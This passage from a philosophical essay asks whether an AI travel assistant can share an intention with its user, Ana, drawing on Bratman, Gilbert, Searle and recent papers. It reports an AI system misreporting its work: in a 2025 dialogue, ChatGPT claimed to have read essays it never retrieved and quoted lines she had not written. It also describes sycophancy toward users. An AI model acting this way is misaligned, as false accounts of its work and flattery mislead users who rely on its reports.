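The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar test for groups. Philip Pettit argues that some well-organised groups have minds of their own, because their goals and representations make sense of what they do, and they revise those representations in response to evidence. The case for a group mind fails if someone else's attitudes fully explain the group's behaviour. This test gives a mixed result for the assistant. Ana supplied its goal and its developers shaped how it pursues goals, but neither she nor the developers decided that it should look up the 10:40.

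Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), examine whether language models have internal representations and stable dispositions to act. On representations, they discuss a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes predicted from the network's activations whether each of the board's 64 squares was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent, although nobody had described the board to the network. They conclude that language models represent the world.

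Goldstein and Levinstein are undecided about whether models have goals. Models' behaviour in games suggests that they make plans, but their outputs may not be stable enough for goals to be the best explanation. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever argue more directly that models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions.

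### More demanding accounts

Searle held that mental states are biological phenomena, like digestion, so a program could not have intentions however well it behaved. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), which bases its definitions broadly on his work, holds that a mental state is about something only if that thing is presented to a subject, for example as threatening or desirable. An accurate internal map of an Othello board would therefore not be enough to make a system's state about the board.

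Donald Davidson argued instead that an intention requires many related beliefs. Someone can intend to pour a cup of coffee only if they believe, for example, that coffee is a liquid and that liquids can be poured. Strasser and Wilby, in *The AI-Stance* (2023), reject both views. They point out that infants seem to take part in joint activities without having such a network of beliefs, and suggest that living bodies may be only one way to realise agency.

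The reply to Searle shows only that computers might be agents, since there might be other ways of realising agency without computers being one of them. Davidson's requirement may be less of a problem for a language model than for an infant, because the model can say a great deal about coffee, liquids and pouring. But it is doubtful whether these statements form a coherent set of beliefs, since a model's answers can change a lot with the wording of a question.

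The philosophers Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a system's words have literal meaning only if it has certain intentions, and that language models cannot plausibly have them. Others had suggested that a "lightweight" intention to belong to a linguistic community might be enough. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that speakers often need more specific intentions to resolve ambiguities. If the assistant has been discussing both trains and hotels with Ana and writes "The cheaper one is full", a general intention to use English correctly does not determine whether it means a train or a hotel.

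In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) also see good reasons to doubt that chatbots have communicative intentions, but they think chatbots' sentences are meaningful anyway. Their account of meaning relies on social conventions and on the mechanical side of how people produce language. If they are right, Ana can learn from the assistant's message that her train is cancelled, even if the assistant intended nothing by it. In that case, the fact that its messages make sense is not good evidence that it has intentions.

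*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a theory that a model's words get their meaning from a mapping between its internal states and the world. A model could use such a mapping without intending to. The paper finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the forms of agency people sometimes attribute to them.

So the second premise is true if Searle's theory of intention is right, but doubtful on a functional or interpretationist theory, at least for a well-defined task such as booking a train.

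### Four conditions for a current assistant

Even if the assistant has intentions in the functional sense, it can share one with Ana only when its intention is related to hers in the right way. Bratman's account suggests three tests for this relation, and Cohen and Levesque's suggests a fourth.

The first is persistence interdependence, where each party keeps the intention if and only if the other does. In a passage that Butterfill quotes, Bratman adds that this must be because each will know whether the other still has the intention, and will adjust to that knowledge as a rational planner would. The assistant would have to stop looking for trains when it learned that Ana's meeting had moved online, without being told to. Ana would have to give up on arranging the trip with the assistant if it stopped helping. Ana would easily meet her condition, since she would just use another app, but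 it is less certain that the assistant would meet its own. Assistants generally stop when users tell them to, but models often have trouble when a user revises or withdraws a request. A sceptic could add that an assistant that stops on command is only obeying, and is not responding to what its partner now intends.

For their sub-plans to mesh, the assistant would have to aim for a plan that both can carry out, and change its own part if it conflicts with hers. Asking whether she minds an early start would suggest that it is doing this, and researchers have trained models to ask such questions. But models tend to answer too early and then rely on their own guesses, which is evidence that they don't mesh their plans with the user's.

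Plans can also mesh when goals differ. Butterfill describes two people who each intend that they do something together, but have different activities in mind. If their sub-plans are compatible, they meet conditions much like Bratman's but have only what Butterfill calls an "unshared intention". This could happen with an assistant. Stone and Stojnić describe *sycophancy*, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear even if it is wrong, which is apparently a side effect of training on human preferences. Suppose Ana intends that she and the assistant get her to Leeds on time, while the assistant's goal is a conversation that pleases her. Finding a good train serves both goals, but the goals conflict when the assistant has to tell her that her plan won't work.

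Strasser and Wilby doubt that existing machines can intend an end. Someone who helps make hollandaise sauce at gunpoint contributes without intending the end, so the cooking is not truly collaborative. They argue that a machine may be expert at choosing means, but a designer or user sets its ends, and it cannot evaluate or reconsider them. However, a human travel agent also takes the destination from the client and can still sincerely adopt it as a goal.

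Reconsidering a goal is a harder test. Strasser and Wilby thought it would require artificial general intelligence, which they considered unlikely in the near future. A current assistant can easily suggest that Ana join the meeting by video instead. This could count as reconsidering her goal of getting to Leeds, or only as finding another means to her wider goal of taking part in the meeting.

Openness looks easier to satisfy, because Ana and the assistant both have access to the conversation. *Acting with AI* requires common knowledge, but Bratman's recent version does not. The main difficulty is that Ana may be mistaken about what is in the open. People tend to credit conversational programs with more complex abilities than they have (the *ELIZA effect*). Ana also can't see what the assistant does between messages, so she has to rely on its own descriptions.

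Those descriptions can be false, as they were in a dialogue that Stone and Stojnić discuss. In June 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg published screenshots of a conversation in which she asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It offered to read them "the same way an editor or agent would". She sent a link, and it called the essay "a stunning piece" although it had not retrieved the text. When she asked whether it was actually reading her essays, it said it had read "every word" and quoted lines she had not written. It eventually admitted that it could not open one of the links, but still falsely implied that it had read others.

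A partner committed to reporting failure, as Cohen and Levesque require, would have told her immediately that it could not open the links, and kept trying until she understood. Stone and Stojnić chose the dialogue because it was a spectacular failure, and the system dates from early 2025, so the example doesn't show how often current assistants fail to report a problem. Designers can also build assistants to do so. Cohen and Levesque define the commitment by what an agent continues to want, so on a functional account, an assistant that reliably reported failures and followed up until the user understood would come close to meeting their requirement.

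### What failing Bratman's conditions would show

Bratman now offers his conditions for shared intention only as sufficient, so the assistant and Ana might still share an intention even if the assistant does not aim for sub-plans that mesh. *Acting with AI* says that five conditions "must obtain" for two agents to act jointly, but it cites Bratman's 1992 article, which predates that change.

Butterfill cites studies in which infants begin to take part in joint activities with adults at 12 to 18 months, and 14-month-olds try to re-engage a partner who has stopped. Yet in another study, three- and five-year-olds did not take another person's actions into account when planning their own. If these children act jointly, they do so without the kind of planning that Bratman describes.

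A critic who wants to rule out a shared intention needs a condition that every shared intention must meet. The best candidate is that each party has intentions, so the argument depends again on the second premise.

### Whether a machine can owe anything

Gilbert would also require that the parties owe it to each other to do their parts. It is unclear whether the assistant could owe Ana a search for trains. She could rebuke it for stopping, but Strasser and Wilby observe that blaming or forgiving artificial systems seems senseless, and that we have no idea how to punish them. Gilbert's obligations are not moral ones, though, so a system need not be a moral agent to have them. But the parties to a joint commitment must express their readiness for it, and producing the right words may not be enough. In Guinzburg's dialogue, ChatGPT wrote "I owe you a full, honest response here" just before misleading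 her again.

If the assistant were a party to a joint commitment, Ana would have obligations to it too, and could not abandon the plan without its agreement unless they had an understanding that either could stop. Few people would accept this. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari, 2025) makes a related argument that language models are not cooperative conversational partners. It argues that participants in cooperative conversation respect each other, that we ought to respect those who respect us, and that we don't owe language models this kind of respect. But someone who already thinks that models are cooperative partners could use the first two premises to conclude that we do owe them respect.

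If Gilbert is right that shared intentions always create obligations, Ana and her assistant probably do not share one. Bratman, however, argues that people can share an intention without owing each other anything. If he is right, the argument from obligation fails, even if machines cannot owe anything.

The obligation might instead belong to the company that provides the assistant. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that the name "Samuel" in automated bank messages refers to a particular person because the bank and its clients share a standing intention that it should, even if nobody is consciously thinking about him. Similarly, Ana and the company might share a general intention that the company will help her travel, which it would carry out through the assistant.

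### Understanding as symptom and as signal

Schlangen also looks for someone who can be held responsible. When researchers test a system, they treat a correct answer as a *symptom* of understanding, evidence of what is going on inside the system. In ordinary use, people treat an answer as a *signal*, an offer of commitment. If the assistant writes "I'll find you a later train", Ana expects to be able to ask why it chose a particular train, and she expects someone to take responsibility if the reasons are poor. Schlangen considers it "more than questionable" whether commitment can ever do without human involvement. If it cannot, a system could keep improving on tests without becoming able to make a commitment.

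He says he can only scratch the surface of the issue, and he does not argue for the doubt in detail. Giving reasons and taking responsibility also seem separable. Eva can already explain why it needs to know a user's age. Taking responsibility is harder for a machine, because someone has to bear the cost of a mistake. Strasser and Wilby ask whether artificial systems could take responsibility if they had liability insurance, but a person or company would presumably still have to pay for the insurance.

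### Acting on a pretence

Herbert Clark and Kerstin Fischer explain how people talk to machines without assuming that machines have intentions. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science summarises their 2023 paper, people tacitly know that artificial agents are not real agents. People see these agents as depicting fictional characters, and pretend that they are dealing with a real agent of a nonstandard type. They then try to establish common ground consistent with this pretence.

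People have plenty of practice tracking fictional characters' common ground. In *Hamlet*, the audience understands that Gertrude knows Polonius is behind the wall hanging and knows that Hamlet is unaware of it. On Clark and Fischer's view, Ana and the assistant could share an intention within the pretence, but not outside it.

This explains how someone can chat easily with a program without believing it has a mind. It fits less well with Ana getting a real ticket, since actors who pretend to buy one don't get one. Clark and Fischer could answer that the assistant really sells her a ticket, as a ticket machine does, and that only the partnership is pretend.

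Some people also don't seem to be pretending. *What are we doing when we interact with LLMs?* (Strasser, 2024) mentions Blake Lemoine, who claimed that the language model LaMDA was conscious, and users of the companion app Replika who felt they had lost their best friend after an update. The encyclopedia calls chatbots nonstandard partly because they lack biographical memories and because nuclear physicists will wonder whether they can discuss leptons with one. These reasons are dated, since many assistants now remember earlier conversations and current models can discuss leptons at length.

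Philosophers disagree about whether chatbot characters are only fictional. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, use "illusionists" for those who think such characters exist only in the user's mind and have no mental states. Jonathan Birch defends this view by pointing out that several language models may help produce one character in a conversation. If different models answer Ana's messages, it is unclear which of them intends to find her a train. A functionalist could reply that the conversation record carries the goal from one model to the next, much as a case file lets a new clerk continue a colleague's work.

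### Junior partners and shared goals

Strasser and Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Quasi-Sociality*, look for a category between using a tool and interacting socially. They discuss whether future language models might be junior participants in *asymmetric joint actions*. Strasser compares this to an adult and a child doing something together, who do not need the same abilities. The machine would need minimal agency and some ability to anticipate its partner's actions. In the most minimal case, only the human has any sense of commitment.

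Ana's assistant might already meet these requirements. But if only Ana is committed, she cannot rely on the assistant to tell her when something goes wrong, which is much of what she wants from a partner.

In *Artificial interactive systems as non-social agents*, Franda and Sansò (2025) object to the comparison with children because children and animals have emotions that help them connect with others, and artificial systems do not. Franda and Sansò propose that such systems are non-social agents, which can act with purpose but cannot enter into genuine social relations. Emotions do seem important when an adult plays with a toddler, but it is less obvious that two parties need an emotional connection to book a train together.

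Butterfill's notion of a *collective goal* requires even less. He defines a goal as an outcome to which actions are directed. Several agents' actions have a collective goal if they are directed to the same outcome, and not just because each action is directed to it separately. He argues that actions have a collective goal if they are coordinated in a way that would normally make the outcome more likely.

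When the assistant reserves a seat and Ana pays for it before the reservation expires, they coordinate in a way that normally makes her more likely to get to Leeds on time. If the assistant counts as an agent, her arrival is then a collective goal, even if they don't share an intention. Ana's statement "We're trying to find a later train" could be true in this modest sense.

However, this notion is so broad that ants carrying a leaf together would probably satisfy it. It also does not specify what either party should do when the coordination fails, so it cannot explain why the assistant should tell Ana that a reservation has fallen through.

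### Having a shared intention and modelling one

An assistant could represent everything that Bratman's account would put in its partner model, including Ana's sub-plans and what her intention depends on, without sharing an intention with her. A detective can likewise work out that two suspects intend to rob a bank together, and which of them will drive, without sharing their intention. If a system correctly describes what two people jointly intend, this shows that it can model a shared intention, but not that it can have one. Schlangen makes a similar distinction when he suggests that language models may be able to *model* language understanding but not to understand language.

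For Ana's purposes, a good model may be enough if the assistant acts on it, for example by telling her about the cancellation.

If the assistant shares an intention with Ana in a functional or interpretationist sense, then it has at least one mental state in that sense, but this does not imply that it is conscious. Lederman and Mahowald say they make no claims about consciousness, and Goldstein and Levinstein note that a system with desires might also have to be conscious before anyone could harm it.

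Failing to share an intention with Ana also wouldn't show that the assistant has no mind. It might have beliefs and goals but be unable to take on obligations, or its goals might differ from hers. Strangers who avoid each other on a crowded pavement have minds but share no intention to walk together.
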